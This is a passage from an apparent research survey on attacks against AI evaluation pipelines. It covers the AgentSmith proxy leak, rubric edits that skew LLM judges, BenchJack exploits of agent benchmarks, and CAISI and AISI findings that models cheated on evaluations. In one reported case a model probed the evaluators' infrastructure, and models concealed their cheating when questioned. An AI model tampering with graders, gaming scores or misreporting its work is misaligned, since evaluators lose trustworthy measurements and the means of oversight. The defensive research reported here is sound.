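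Researchers at Noma Security found a way to abuse the library and named the flaw AgentSmith (The Hacker News, 2025). By their account, an attacker creates an agent (a prompt packaged with a choice of model and settings) and sets it to send requests through the attacker's own proxy, a server that passes messages between the user and the model. Anyone who tries the agent from the public library then sends the attacker every prompt and uploaded file, along with the key to their OpenAI account. If the user copies the agent into a company's own workspace, the proxy setting is copied too, and the leak continues.

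Noma reported the flaw on October 29, 2024, and LangChain released a fix on November 6. The public learned of it in June 2025. The researchers rated its severity at 8.8 out of 10. In a more reassuring statement, included in BeyondMachines' *LangChain patches vulnerability called "AgentSmith" that exposed API Keys and user data*, LangChain said that the flaw was limited to public sharing, had not affected private agents or enterprise deployments, and could have harmed only the small share of users who chose to interact with a malicious prompt. Both accounts can be right, because an attacker could not break into a company's private workspace, but an employee could bring the malicious agent into it.

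AgentSmith mainly threatened confidentiality, but the proxy could also alter the model's replies, according to Hackread's *AgentSmith Flaw in LangSmith's Prompt Hub Exposed User API Keys, Data*. If the model were a judge, an attacker could change its verdicts without changing the template, the submission or the model. The flaw has been demonstrated, but neither Noma nor LangChain found any sign that anyone had exploited it.

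LangChain's fix added warnings for users who copied an agent that had its own proxy. A related flaw remained in the LangSmith software that developers install to fetch prompts automatically. MITRE published the official record of this second flaw, *CVE-2026-45134* (2026), on May 27. Whether a prompt came from the developer's own organisation or from a stranger, the software turned the downloaded file into working program objects, using whatever settings the file contained.

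Those settings can include the system message, the template, the model name and the address requests are sent to. The vendor's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2582* (2026), therefore tells developers to treat a prompt as "executable configuration rather than plain text". In an evaluation pipeline, a stranger's file could replace the judge's rubric or swap a strong judge model for one that is easier to fool. The stranger could also publish a harmless file and change it later, so a pipeline that downloads the latest version before each run might use a template its owner has never read.

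The flaw has a severity score of 7.1, based on a high impact on confidentiality and a low impact on integrity. Those ratings may be reasonable for most applications, where the worst outcome is a stolen key or leaked documents. An evaluator might well reverse them, because a public benchmark may have few secrets but is worthless if someone else can set its criteria.

LangChain now blocks public prompts by default, starting with version 0.8.0 of its Python software and version 0.6.0 for JavaScript. Developers who want to use one must turn on an option with "dangerously" in its name. The company advises reviewing the prompt first, because trusting the account that published it is not enough. This goes further than the 2024 warnings, which still allowed public prompts by default.

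The block does not apply to prompts from the developer's own organisation. Anyone who obtains a colleague's account or a leaked access key can still upload a malicious prompt there, and the software will fetch it without additional warning. In December 2025, Miggo Security found a way to take over LangSmith accounts. A logged-in user could expose their account just by visiting a malicious website or clicking a malicious link. LangChain fixed its cloud service within about two weeks and released a patch on December 20 for customers who run LangSmith on their own machines, but those customers remained exposed until they installed it.

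## Rubric edits that pass validation and change the verdicts

Comparing a judge's scores with human ratings would expose the 0.3 deduction in Guo and Cai's example, but some altered rubrics pass that check. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) produced rubrics that kept a judge about as accurate as before on the benchmark used to test it but made it much less accurate on the material it was meant to judge. They call this rubric-induced preference drift.

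Teams often rewrite rubrics, mostly to remove ambiguities. They usually accept a new version if the judge agrees with existing labels at least as often as before. Then they use the judge on other material that has few or no labels and assume its accuracy carries over.

### Two conditions

Ding and colleagues studied judges that choose the better of two responses. Let *A*(*R*) be the share of pairs on which a judge using rubric *R* picks the response that the reference labels prefer. Changing the rubric from *R* to *R*′ causes drift if

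$$A_{\text{bench}}(R') \geq A_{\text{bench}}(R) - \varepsilon$$

$$A_{\text{target}}(R') < A_{\text{target}}(R) - \tau$$

After the edit, the judge's agreement with the reference stays the same on the benchmark, within a small tolerance ε, but falls by more than a margin τ on the target domain, which is the material the evaluator wants judged. The judge model, the requests and the responses don't change.

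A rubric edit can pass validation and still change the verdicts because accuracy measures only how many pairs a rubric gets wrong, not which ones. Two rubrics that are each 70% accurate could disagree on as many as 60% of pairs if their errors don't overlap. A rubric that gives too much weight to brevity will also lose little accuracy on a benchmark where the better answer is usually the shorter one.

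### What the editor needs

The editor in this scenario can rewrite the judge's instructions, run the judge and read its replies. The editor cannot see or change the model's weights, and cannot alter the requests or the responses.

The editor also needs labelled examples from the target domain. Ding and colleagues used 1,000 target pairs to guide the rewriting and another 1,000 to choose among the results, plus the same number of benchmark pairs at each step. They describe this as limited access, but the evaluator in their scenario cannot check the target domain at all. A contractor who labels data and also edits rubrics might have this access, but an outsider probably would not.

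A second language model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the new rubrics. A program discarded versions that did badly on the benchmark, kept those of the rest that did worst on the target, and sent them back for further revision. The feedback on the target examples was misleading, so DeepSeek-V3 revised the rubrics to fix mistakes the judge had not made. Nobody asked it for a biased rubric, and a search of its output for hostile instructions would find none.

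### Results on seven pairs of datasets

Ding and colleagues used Alibaba's Qwen3-14B as the main judge and tested it on 1,000 unseen pairs from each domain. For harmlessness, they drew on labelled responses from PKU-SafeRLHF, RMB and Anthropic's hh-rlhf. For helpfulness, they used UltraFeedback as the benchmark and, as the targets, three categories of conversation from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers.

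| Benchmark | Target | Benchmark accuracy | Target accuracy | Fall on target, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | RMB | 68.6% → 70.6% | 82.6% → 54.7% | 27.9 |
| UltraFeedback | Arena, real-world | 72.8% → 73.2% | 61.9% → 52.4% | 9.5 |
| hh-rlhf | PKU-SafeRLHF | 67.4% → 69.1% | 69.8% → 62.7% | 7.1 |
| UltraFeedback | Arena, creative writing | 72.8% → 72.1% | 59.1% → 54.5% | 4.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Arena, problem solving | 72.8% → 73.0% | 61.5% → 57.6% | 3.9 |
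| PKU-SafeRLHF | hh-rlhf | 69.5% → 70.3% | 67.3% → 64.1% | 3.2 |
| RMB | PKU-SafeRLHF | 81.7% → 85.6% | 69.0% → 67.4% | 1.6 |

In the first row, the judge's correct verdicts on the target fell from 826 to 547, and random guessing would give about 500. The two-point gain on the benchmark is within sampling error, but a team checking the new rubric would have seen a slight improvement and no reason to reject it.

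That row is also an outlier. The median fall is 4.6 points, and the smallest comes from the same two datasets with their roles reversed. An evaluator who had validated the rubric on RMB would have seen the 27.9-point loss immediately. The size of the drift therefore depends heavily on which benchmark the evaluator happens to use. (The 27.9-point figure also appears in *When Rubrics Backfire*, a conference version of the same work, so it is not a replication.)

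The altered rubrics also worked on judges they were not developed on. With the rubric from the first row, target accuracy fell from 82.2% to 60.5% on Google's Gemma 3 27B and from 73.1% to 54.3% on DeepSeek-V3, while benchmark accuracy rose on both. In the helpfulness settings tested on these two judges, target accuracy fell by 2 to 7 points. The null model's optimised replies transferred poorly because they relied on quirks of one model, whereas a rubric is plain language that any competent judge is supposed to follow.

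Ding and colleagues repeated the search with a smaller Gemma model as the development judge. They call the harmlessness results weaker and more mixed, but that is partly because they measured the absolute gap between benchmark and target accuracy. Gemma 3 27B had been more accurate on RMB than on the benchmark, so when its RMB accuracy fell from 82.9% to 61.9%, the gap shrank from 24.2 points to 4.4. Target accuracy fell in all 12 combinations of judge and dataset.

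### Drift without an attack

Ordinary rubric refinement also caused some drift. In one comparison, a language model wrote alternative rubrics from general guidelines, without feedback on their performance. On Qwen3-14B, the selected alternatives lowered target accuracy by 2.1 to 4.7 points and slightly raised benchmark accuracy in all four main settings.

However, Ding and colleagues selected these alternatives the same way as the attack rubrics. From as many as 30 candidates, they took the one with the lowest target accuracy that still passed the benchmark check. An honest editor would not select for low target accuracy, and so would probably do less damage on average. Still, the comparison shows that some rubrics written without bad intent can be several points less accurate on the target, and that an editor cannot use the benchmark to avoid them.

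Another comparison method, few-shot refinement, cut accuracy on RMB from 82.6% to 58.7%. This method is the first stage of the attack and uses the same misleading feedback, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary editing, but it suggests that most of the accuracy loss came early in the search.

### What a reviewer would see

The reviewer in this study was another language model. It compared each altered rubric with the original 30 times and preferred the altered one every time in all four main settings. Ding and colleagues conclude that poor rubric quality cannot explain the drift.

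The reviewer was instructed to value a clear decision procedure, so it may have chosen the altered rubrics for their format. The original helpfulness rubric, taken from MT-Bench, is a single block of advice, while the altered ones have headings, numbered criteria and tie-breaking rules. The rubrics from the undirected search also won all 30 comparisons on both helpfulness settings. Whatever the reason, a team that used a language model to approve rubric edits would have approved all four attack rubrics.

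A person comparing the two versions might have noticed more. Ding and colleagues describe such edits as preserving the criteria, which seems generous. The original helpfulness rubric lists depth, creativity and level of detail among the merits and instructs the judge to ignore length. The altered versions drop these merits from the criteria, penalise unrequested context, and settle near-ties in favour of the shorter answer. The original harmlessness rubric gives credit for steering a user toward something safer, whereas the altered version used with RMB counts almost any elaboration on a harmful request as extra risk.

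One published example uses the question "Do you cheat when playing games?" In the reference labels, the better answer says no and explains why cheating is unfair. With an altered rubric, the judge chose an answer that only denied cheating, because that answer engaged less with the premise.

All of these changes are defensible, and some users would welcome them. A reviewer would see the harm only if they knew that the target labels tend to favour fuller answers. A change-approval process would record who made such an edit but might well approve it. In *RIFT*, Qi, Dickens and colleagues offer reviewers some help with a taxonomy of eight ways rubrics fail. They developed it because aggregate results alone give no principled way to diagnose a faulty rubric.

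### From biased labels to trained models

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces how rubrics developed from marking schemes into training signals. A drifting rubric can therefore change both a model's scores and how it behaves.

Ding and colleagues tested this by having Qwen3-14B label 20,000 pairs from each domain, once with the original rubric and once with an altered one. They then trained one copy of a model on each set of labels using direct preference optimisation, which, like SecAlign, learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Finally, they gave both copies 1,000 new prompts from each domain and asked DeepSeek-V3 which copy had answered better.

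The table shows the win rate of the copy trained on the altered rubric's labels, for Llama models with 8 billion parameters. A win rate of 50% would mean no difference. The helpfulness labels come from the UltraFeedback and real-world setting, and the harmlessness labels from the hh-rlhf and PKU-SafeRLHF setting.

| Training pairs | Test prompts | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Target | 40.2% | 41.7% |
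| Benchmark | Benchmark | 43.1% | 33.7% |
| Both | Target | 43.0% | 34.1% |
| Both | Benchmark | 39.7% | 23.9% |

On benchmark pairs, judges using the altered rubrics were slightly more accurate than judges using the originals, yet models trained on their labels did worse on benchmark prompts. Ding and colleagues point out that training changes what a model writes, so a judge validated on a fixed set of responses has not been validated on the new ones. The direction of the errors probably matters too, because scattered labelling mistakes partly cancel out in training, whereas mistakes that all favour short answers teach a model to write short answers. In the published examples, one trained model gave one-word answers where a brief explanation would have helped, and another refused harmless questions.

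For helpfulness, DeepSeek-V3's instructions were almost word for word the original rubric, which biased the comparison towards the copy trained on that rubric's labels. But two reward models, which score responses without a rubric, also favoured that copy. They typically gave the other copy a win rate of around 40%, so the direction of the result looks sound.

### Examples, votes and a second benchmark

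Ding and colleagues tried three common safeguards. They added worked examples of correct judgments from outside the target domain to the judge's prompt. They took a majority vote of Qwen3-14B, Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek-V3. They also required a rubric to pass on a second benchmark before accepting it. The table gives accuracy on the target domain, with Qwen3-14B as the judge in every column except the majority vote.

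| Benchmark and target | Original rubric | Altered rubric | With four examples | Three-judge vote | Second benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, real-world | 61.9% | 52.4% | 52.8% | 56.1% | 57.6% |
| UltraFeedback, creative writing | 59.1% | 54.5% | 53.5% | 55.0% | 56.6% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, RMB | 82.6% | 54.7% | 57.3% | 56.9% | 54.7% |
| hh-rlhf, PKU-SafeRLHF | 69.8% | 62.7% | 62.7% | 62.8% | 65.0% |

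The worked examples had an inconsistent effect on accuracy. With Gemma 3 27B, four examples raised it on RMB from 60.5% to 67.8%, but two examples lowered it on the real-world questions from 58.3% to 51.2%.

The second benchmark helped most in three of the four settings but not at all in the worst one, where the harmful rubric passed both tests. That rubric raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on the second benchmark, RewardBench-Safety, from 86.9% to 89.2% but lowered it by 27.9 points on RMB. Ding and colleagues used the second benchmark only after the search, to choose among the existing candidates. An editor who knew about both benchmarks from the start could search for rubrics that satisfied both, so these results may overstate how well the safeguard works.

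A vote among three judges recovered between 0.1 and 3.7 points compared with Qwen3-14B alone. Even that gain is hard to credit to voting, because the vote was not compared with the same three judges using the original rubric. On RMB, the vote was right 56.9% of the time, while Gemma 3 27B alone was right 60.5% of the time with the same altered rubric.

Committees did much better against injected text in the 2025 experiment, where an attack tuned to one judge often failed on another. They don't give the same protection against an altered rubric, because all the judges share it and are biased in the same direction on the same pairs. Suppose the fuller answer is better in half the pairs, the shorter answer is better in the rest, and an altered rubric favours short answers. Three judges each follow the rubric 90% of the time and depart from it at random, so each gets 90% of the first half wrong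 and 90% of the second half right. A majority vote raises both figures to 97%. The vote is still right only half the time overall, as each judge was, but it applies the bias more consistently because it removes most of the random departures.

Adding more judges would not help in this example, because a larger committee's error rate on the first half would be even closer to 100%. Giving each judge a different rubric might help, because an intruder who altered one rubric would then control only one vote.

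### Rewording with no change of meaning

Judges also change their verdicts when somebody rewrites an instruction without meaning to alter it. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, measured this on 25 judges and 880 items. Each judge saw an item under two wordings, such as a question about whether a statement is "factually correct" and one about whether it is "accurate". The judge also answered each version twice, because some verdicts change even when the prompt does not. The cost of rewording is then

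$$\Delta = S_{\text{reworded}} - S_{\text{repeated}}$$

where *S* is the share of items that get the same verdict both times. On average, rewording cost 18.1 percentage points of agreement when judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. It cost 5.7 points on checking facts, 4.5 on choosing the better response and 3.4 on choosing the more relevant passage. Because models from one company tend to share weaknesses, Bellibatlu and colleagues grouped the judges by developer before testing significance. Only the effects on coherence and fact-checking then clearly exceeded their threshold of two points. No independent reviewer checked that the paired wordings mean the same thing, so part of the effect could come from real differences in meaning.

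A smaller test in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave two judges ten questions under two equivalent templates, with 20 trials of each. The majority verdict changed between templates in 5 of the 20 judge-question pairs.

Rewording can also change the ranking of the models under test. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, ranked four models with five wordings of the same judge prompt. The ranking never changed when the judge rated everyday dialogue, but when it marked factual answers against a key, 43.3% of the models' positions changed from one wording to another, and one model ranged from first place to last. Someone could therefore try several innocuous wordings and keep the one that puts a favoured model first.

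The usual validation would not expose this either. On three datasets with human scores, the best of the five wordings correlated with those scores only 0.00 to 0.02 more strongly than the default did, even though individual verdicts varied a great deal. Subasic and colleagues measured that variation with Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.89 when they repeated one prompt and much lower when they used five wordings, at 0.24 according to their main text or an average of 0.40 according to their table of results.

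They propose asking each question in several wordings and combining the verdicts, which they found more reliable than combining verdicts from several models. Their best-performing rule accepts a verdict only when more than half of the wordings produce it. This rule correlated better with human scores than a plain average, but it leaves out items without a majority, which are probably the hard ones. When they kept every item and used the average wherever there was no majority, the rule beat the plain average on only one of the three datasets.

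Using several wordings of a rubric might also limit the damage if one is altered, but only if different people wrote and stored them. Paraphrases of one master rubric would all inherit a change to the master. Subasic and colleagues studied only non-malicious paraphrases, and Ding and colleagues tested one rubric at a time.

Judges can also overlook a real change of meaning. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test on 1,000 medical conversations from the HealthBench benchmark, in which the researchers reversed the marking criterion and changed nothing else. Every verdict should have reversed, but only 16.8% did with Gemma and 32.2% with Llama. A small model wrote the reversed criteria and may have written some of them incorrectly, although the researchers checked the rubrics by hand.

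This weakens the earlier expectation that a judge would follow a completely replaced rubric nearly every time. An instruction to give every answer ten out of ten might still work, since it leaves little room for judgment. But a judge with strong built-in standards for medical answers may keep applying them whatever the rubric says. Both an intruder and the judge's owner would find it harder to redirect.

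### The cost of checking the target domain

The direct remedy is to label some target material and test every new rubric on it. The number of labelled pairs required depends on the size of the fall that the evaluator wants to catch. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from accuracy *p*₁ to *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, the standard approximation is

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

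Detecting the fall from 82.6% to 54.7% would take about 40 pairs, the fall from 61.9% to 52.4% about 420, and the 4.6-point fall on creative writing about 1,800. These figures are probably high, because the formula assumes a separate sample for each rubric, and an evaluator can run both rubrics on the same pairs.

If three people label each pair and each judgment takes three minutes, the work takes about 6, 63 and 270 hours. A company or research group could realistically manage 63 hours. For their study, Subasic and colleagues hired ten freelancers to rate 650 items, with at least three ratings per item. Medical or legal material would cost much more to label, because the labellers would need expertise and more time per item. The evaluator also has to label a new sample for each new domain, but can reuse those labels for every later edit to the rubric within that domain, and running the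 judge again is cheap.

An evaluator can start without labels by running the old and new rubrics on the same target pairs and counting the verdicts that change. In the worst case that Ding and colleagues found, at least 27.9% of verdicts must have changed. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested the same model, Qwen3-14B, and found that 13.1% of its choices between responses changed when they reworded a prompt and 8.8% changed when they merely repeated it. The two teams may have run the model with different settings, so an evaluator should measure this baseline on their own judge. Even so, they should question an edit that changes 28% or more of the verdicts.

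The 9.5-point fall in accuracy on real-world questions could be mistaken for that ordinary variation, so detecting it would require some labels. But labellers only need to look at the pairs on which the two rubrics disagree, because the other pairs don't affect the difference in accuracy. If 130 verdicts in 1,000 change, a 9.5-point fall means that about 112 went from right to wrong and only 18 from wrong to right. Labelling about 20 of the changed pairs would probably reveal an imbalance that large. If many more verdicts had changed, with gains and losses closer to even, the labellers would need a larger sample.

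This comparison tests whether the new rubric is worse than the old one. It cannot detect a problem that both share, so the first rubric still needs a full check against labels. The evaluator also has to keep the labelled target sample from anyone editing the rubric, because they could tailor their edits to pass on that sample too.

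## Agent benchmarks where the test-taker could reach the grader

In the rubric experiments, whoever edited the judge's instructions had permission to do so, but an AI agent under test may gain similar access without anyone intending it. Agent benchmarks give the model a practical task, such as fixing a bug or finding something on a website, and a computer to work on. The agent can read and write files, run programs and often use the internet. If part of the grader is on that computer, or depends on something there, the agent may be able to change its own score.

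Evaluators can't simply move all the grading to another machine, because grading most programming tasks involves running the agent's code. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) points out that the agent can keep acting through that code after the agent itself has stopped working. The code can report false results, alter the tests around it or interfere with the program that collects its output.

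An agent can manipulate its grade without seeing the tests. Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, copies its tests into the agent's container (an isolated software environment) only after the agent has finished. But the tests rely on other programs in that container, and the agent may have replaced one of them.

Evaluation software differs in how much of the grader it exposes to the agent. SWE-Lancer grades on the machine the agent used. The SWE-bench software starts a fresh container, but it applies the agent's changes there and determines the result from the test log. Inspect, one of the packages NAAIMES points evaluators to, runs its scoring program outside the agent's container, but the scorer typically runs the agent's code inside that container. The agent therefore shouldn't be able to reach a judge template in Inspect, but it may be able to reach the test results.

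### The Berkeley audits

In April 2026, Hao Wang and four colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published an audit of eight well-known agent benchmarks. Their automated program got very high scores on most of them without solving any tasks. In May, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported on ten benchmarks, including five of the original eight. The April scores below come from Claw Times and agree with *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026).

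| Benchmark | April audit | May audit |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 100% | 500 of 500 tasks |
| SWE-bench Pro | 100% | 731 of 731 |
| Terminal-Bench | 100% | All tasks |
| FieldWorkArena | 100% | Not included |
| CAR-bench | 100% | Not included |
| WebArena | About 100% | 812 of 812 |
| GAIA | 98% | Not included |
| OSWorld | 73% | 369 of 369 |
| FrontierSWE | Not included | 17 of 17 |
| NetArena | Not included | 5,000 of 5,030 |
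| MLE-bench | Not included | 74 of 75 |
| SkillsBench | Not included | 79 of 88 |
| AgentBench | Not included | 300 of 903 |

Secondary reports give different numbers of perfect scores. AI Beat (2026) wrongly gives eight for April. The headline of Buntz's article gives six, but the text lists five at 100% and a sixth at roughly 100%, so the correct count is five, or six with rounding. The often-quoted "nine of ten" refers to near-perfect scores in the May paper. An earlier post on Wang's site, moogician, describes another audit, which found 45 exploits in 13 benchmarks.

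The May figure is slightly generous too. Wang and colleagues write that only AgentBench fell below 90%, but SkillsBench was at 89.8%.

The program BenchJack directs a coding agent to map how a benchmark runs and scores its tasks, search for known kinds of flaws, and then write an exploit and improve it until the score stops rising. The exploit has to run the benchmark in the official way, without changing its code beforehand, and use only information and actions available to a model during the test.

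BenchJack found 219 faults, most of which affected either a single task or a whole benchmark. The benchmark-wide faults produced the high scores. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, the evaluator restored the original test files before grading but did not remove new files, and the exploit added one that changed the reported results.

After a coding agent made one round of repairs to the benchmarks, almost all the original exploits failed. But when BenchJack searched again, it found new ones, and the share of vulnerable tasks fell by more than half on only four of the ten benchmarks. After three rounds, fewer than 10% of tasks on those four were vulnerable, and none were on WebArena or OSWorld. On the other six, the agent and the grader were often too closely connected for a small code change to separate them.

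### Faults that expose a judge's instructions

Wang and colleagues sort the faults into eight classes but do not separate access to judge templates from access to answers or test code. The table regroups seven of the classes by what the agent can reach. The last column is an inference from the kind of access.

| What the agent can reach | Faults | Examples | Could it change a judge's template? |
|---|---|---|---|
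| Test code or results | The agent and grader share an environment, or the grader accepts results that the agent's code could have written | SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench, FrontierSWE | Only if the template is in that environment |
| Answers | Reference answers are available to the agent | WebArena, MLE-bench, NetArena | No |
| The running grading program | The grader executes text from the agent as code | AgentBench, OSWorld, NetArena | Yes, if that program holds the template |
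| The judge's input | Unfiltered agent output goes into the judge's prompt | WebArena, CAR-bench | No, but it may override the template |
| Gaps in the scoring rules | Loose text matching, or checks that the grader skips | WebArena, MLE-bench | No |

The remaining class is excessive permissions, such as administrator rights or unrestricted internet access, which make the other faults easier to exploit.

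The audit has little direct evidence about judge templates. WebArena is the only one of the ten May benchmarks listed as using a judge model, and none of the exploits rewrote a template. WebArena inserts the agent's final answer into the judge's prompt without marking where it begins or ends. The agent can therefore attempt a content-author attack, but it can't edit the judge's instructions. Wang and colleagues place this class toward the less severe end of their scale, partly because its effect depends on the judge model.

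The AgentBench exploit is more worrying for template security. It replaced the answer-comparison function in the running grading program, so later tasks passed automatically. If that program had also held a judge's template, the same access would probably have been enough to change it without altering the approved file on disk.

Wang and colleagues turned their findings into the Agent-Eval Checklist, 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark designers. It covers isolation, handling of agent output, judge models, text matching, scoring logic, permissions and adversarial testing. Under the checklist, designers who use judge models should mark where the agent's text begins and ends, remove instruction-like content from it, require a structured reply from the judge, score specific claims or actions instead of whole transcripts, and compare the judge's scores with rule-based checks where possible.

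The advice to mark off the agent's text has limited support, since quotation marks made almost no difference in Li and colleagues' translation test. Removing instruction-like content wouldn't remove a false claim that someone has already checked the work. The other advice seems more useful, particularly comparing scores with rule-based checks, because persuasive text doesn't affect ordinary code.

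Under the checklist, designers should also include failed or crashed tasks in the average and run an agent that returns an empty answer on every task. If an empty answer scores above zero, the scoring is faulty. This test would not have exposed the null model, whose replies were carefully written, so designers also need someone to attack the pipeline.

### Tampering without being told to cheat

BenchJack's goal was to cheat, but *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) also tested agents that were told only to improve a score. The agents edited code that trains and evaluates small machine-learning models to predict credit risk, classify images or detect sentiment in text. The evaluation script was in the folder they could edit.

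An agent could compromise a run by changing how the score is calculated or reported (evaluator tampering) or by using the held-out test data during training (train/test leakage). Atinafu and Cohen looked for tampering by checking whether the evaluation script had changed and whether the reported score differed from one calculated with a trusted copy. They detected leakage from a log of the files each program opened. If the scores differed but they found no other evidence of tampering or leakage, they called the run inconclusive.

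The study compared four levels of protection. These results come from 120 runs per setting with each of two language models, using a scripted attacker that always tried both kinds of compromise.

| Protection | Tampering succeeded | Leakage succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Score calculated with a trusted external copy | 0% | 100% |
| Test data blocked during training | 100% | 0% |
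| Both | 0% | 0% |

The agents that were not told to cheat tried to tamper with the evaluator in half of their runs and never attempted leakage. The tampering succeeded whenever the evaluator was editable. Locking the evaluator reduced successful tampering to zero. The agent could still edit its own copy of the script, but the score came from the trusted copy.

The 50% figure is weak evidence about current agents. The language models were TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, and Qwen1.5-7B, both small and old. Atinafu and Cohen ran each model in two agent designs and found a 50% tampering rate for both models. They don't give separate rates for the designs, so one may have edited the evaluator every time and the other never. Any edit to the evaluation script also counted as an attempt, even though a weak model might change the wrong file by mistake. The edits weren't all harmless, though,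 since reported scores tended to exceed the trusted ones when the evaluator was editable.

Locking the evaluator increased the median running time by about 25–31% for these agents. Both protections together added only about 2% for a control agent that changed nothing. The other agents triggered more evaluations and therefore more trusted checks. Even a 31% increase seems reasonable if the alternative is a score that the test-taker can write.

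The detector raised no false alarms in the control runs, but the control agent made no edits, so these runs do not show whether the detector would flag an agent that had a good reason to repair the evaluation script. Atinafu and Cohen acknowledge that the file log could also miss files opened by a separate program.

### Cheating in government evaluation logs

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, searched its own records for cheating by much stronger models, and Hamin and Edelman published the results in December 2025. They define evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator implemented it. This counts as cheating even if the model breaks no explicit rule, because the score is misleading either way.

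CAISI divides cheating into solution contamination, where the model finds information that gives away the solution, and grader gaming, where it satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the intended task. The rates below are the shares of logs in which the model succeeded by cheating. They are lower bounds because the search may have missed cases.

| Benchmark | Type of cheating | Share of logs |
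|---|---|---|
| Cybench, hacking puzzles | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software bugs | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software bugs | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's internal version | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

On Cybench, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 found published solutions online. On CVE-Bench, models were supposed to exploit a particular software flaw, but several crashed the target server in some other way. Averages across models can hide differences between them. All five cases of grader gaming on SWE-bench Verified came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which gamed the grader on about 1% of the 498 tasks it attempted.

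Failed attempts were much more common. CAISI found that models edited the test files on SWE-bench Verified, but every attempt it detected failed because the evaluation software restored the files before grading. BenchJack later got around this simple protection by adding a new file.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that every model it had tested for cheating had attempted it in cybersecurity evaluations. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts an action as cheating if it falls outside the task's scope or breaks its rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models and that the rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%. That rate isn't comparable with CAISI's percentages, which cover only successful cheating. AISI staff manually review transcripts before publishing capability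 results, and to the institute's knowledge, no undetected cheating has affected those results.

In the most serious case, AISI had accidentally set an impossible task. The model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure. This triggered a security alert but caused no damage or leak. According to AISI, the attempt could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure.

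When asked whether they had cheated, the models didn't consistently acknowledge their attempts, and they described the attempts as wrong less than half the time. The cheating often didn't appear in their written reasoning either. AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and suspects that training methods matter more.

Both institutes used language models to search the transcripts. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* explains that each reviewer model received a rubric with examples, the transcript, the original score and the intended solution. CAISI combined the confidence ratings of several reviewer models, and people checked every reported success. An agent that knows about the review could write text in its transcript to influence these models, so their templates need as much protection as those of any other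 judge.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends this kind of review, followed by human checks. It also advises evaluators to stop agents from editing files used in scoring, remove leaked solutions, add checks the agent doesn't know about, and state the rules clearly in the task. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations fully offline. In cyber evaluations, it allows agents to install software packages and visit approved sites.

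CAISI asks benchmark developers to specify what access an agent should have, because otherwise two evaluators may run different tests under the same name. CAISI found that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without. It also had to correct one of its own CVE-Bench prompts, which had forbidden any search for further details of a vulnerability, although CAISI considered downloading the affected program's source code reasonable. Clearer rules also reduced false alarms from the transcript reviewers.

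### Whether the exploits assume too much access

Critics of the Berkeley work argue that some of the exploits prove very little. An agent with administrator rights can obviously change what other programs on the machine report, and a sound evaluation setup would not grant those rights. They add that showing how a model could cheat does not establish that models had done so.

The first objection does not hold for the benchmarks as published, though it is right about good security. Wang and colleagues found that seven of the ten came with containers that lacked standard restrictions on user rights, network access or changes to system files. An evaluator who followed the instructions would have granted the access that the exploits needed. Some developers run these benchmarks with stronger protections of their own, so the audit scores do not measure how much any published result was inflated.

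Two of the results depend on assumptions that favor the exploit. On WebArena, the agent and the judge send their requests to the same address, and the auditors' stand-in for the agent's model answered both, so the exploit in effect graded its own work on tasks that use a judge. A real model under test would not normally receive the judge's requests. On FrontierSWE, the auditors could not obtain the original software images when they tested the repairs, so most tasks ran with an empty project folder, and some grading scripts stopped before the new protections started. The exploit also worked on tasks where the protections did run, but the 100% score after repairs partly reflects this incomplete setup.

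In real runs, models often cheated using ordinary access. According to moogician, IQuest-Coder-V1 looked up the answer in the project's edit history in 24.4% of its SWE-bench runs. Correcting for this lowered its score from 81.4% to 76.2%. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (Vaughan, 2026) reports a much larger difference for GLM-5.2, 21.48 points between its baseline and anti-hacking scores. Removing administrator rights would not stop an agent from reading the edit history or searching the web.

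Models have tampered with graders too. Wang and colleagues report that the evaluation organisation METR found OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploiting the scoring in more than 30% of runs. Houlamy and colleagues describe a METR case in which a model replaced the evaluator with a program that accepted every submission.

People who enter agents in benchmarks may also cheat, and they have access that the model lacks. The Terminal-Bench team found that one company had stored encrypted solutions in its agent, and that another had uploaded the test files with its agent, which the company called an accident. The team removed both from the leaderboard. In a third case, an agent fetched solutions from the internet, and the team changed the scores for those runs to zero. The team now requires a full record of every passing run and uses an agent judge to check the records.

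Harbor's *rewardhackbench*, a collection of 1,000 labelled Terminal-Bench runs, has 469 examples of cheating through the surrounding software and 373 of a model exploiting a task. Harbor made the collection to test cheating detectors, so these figures don't show how common cheating is.

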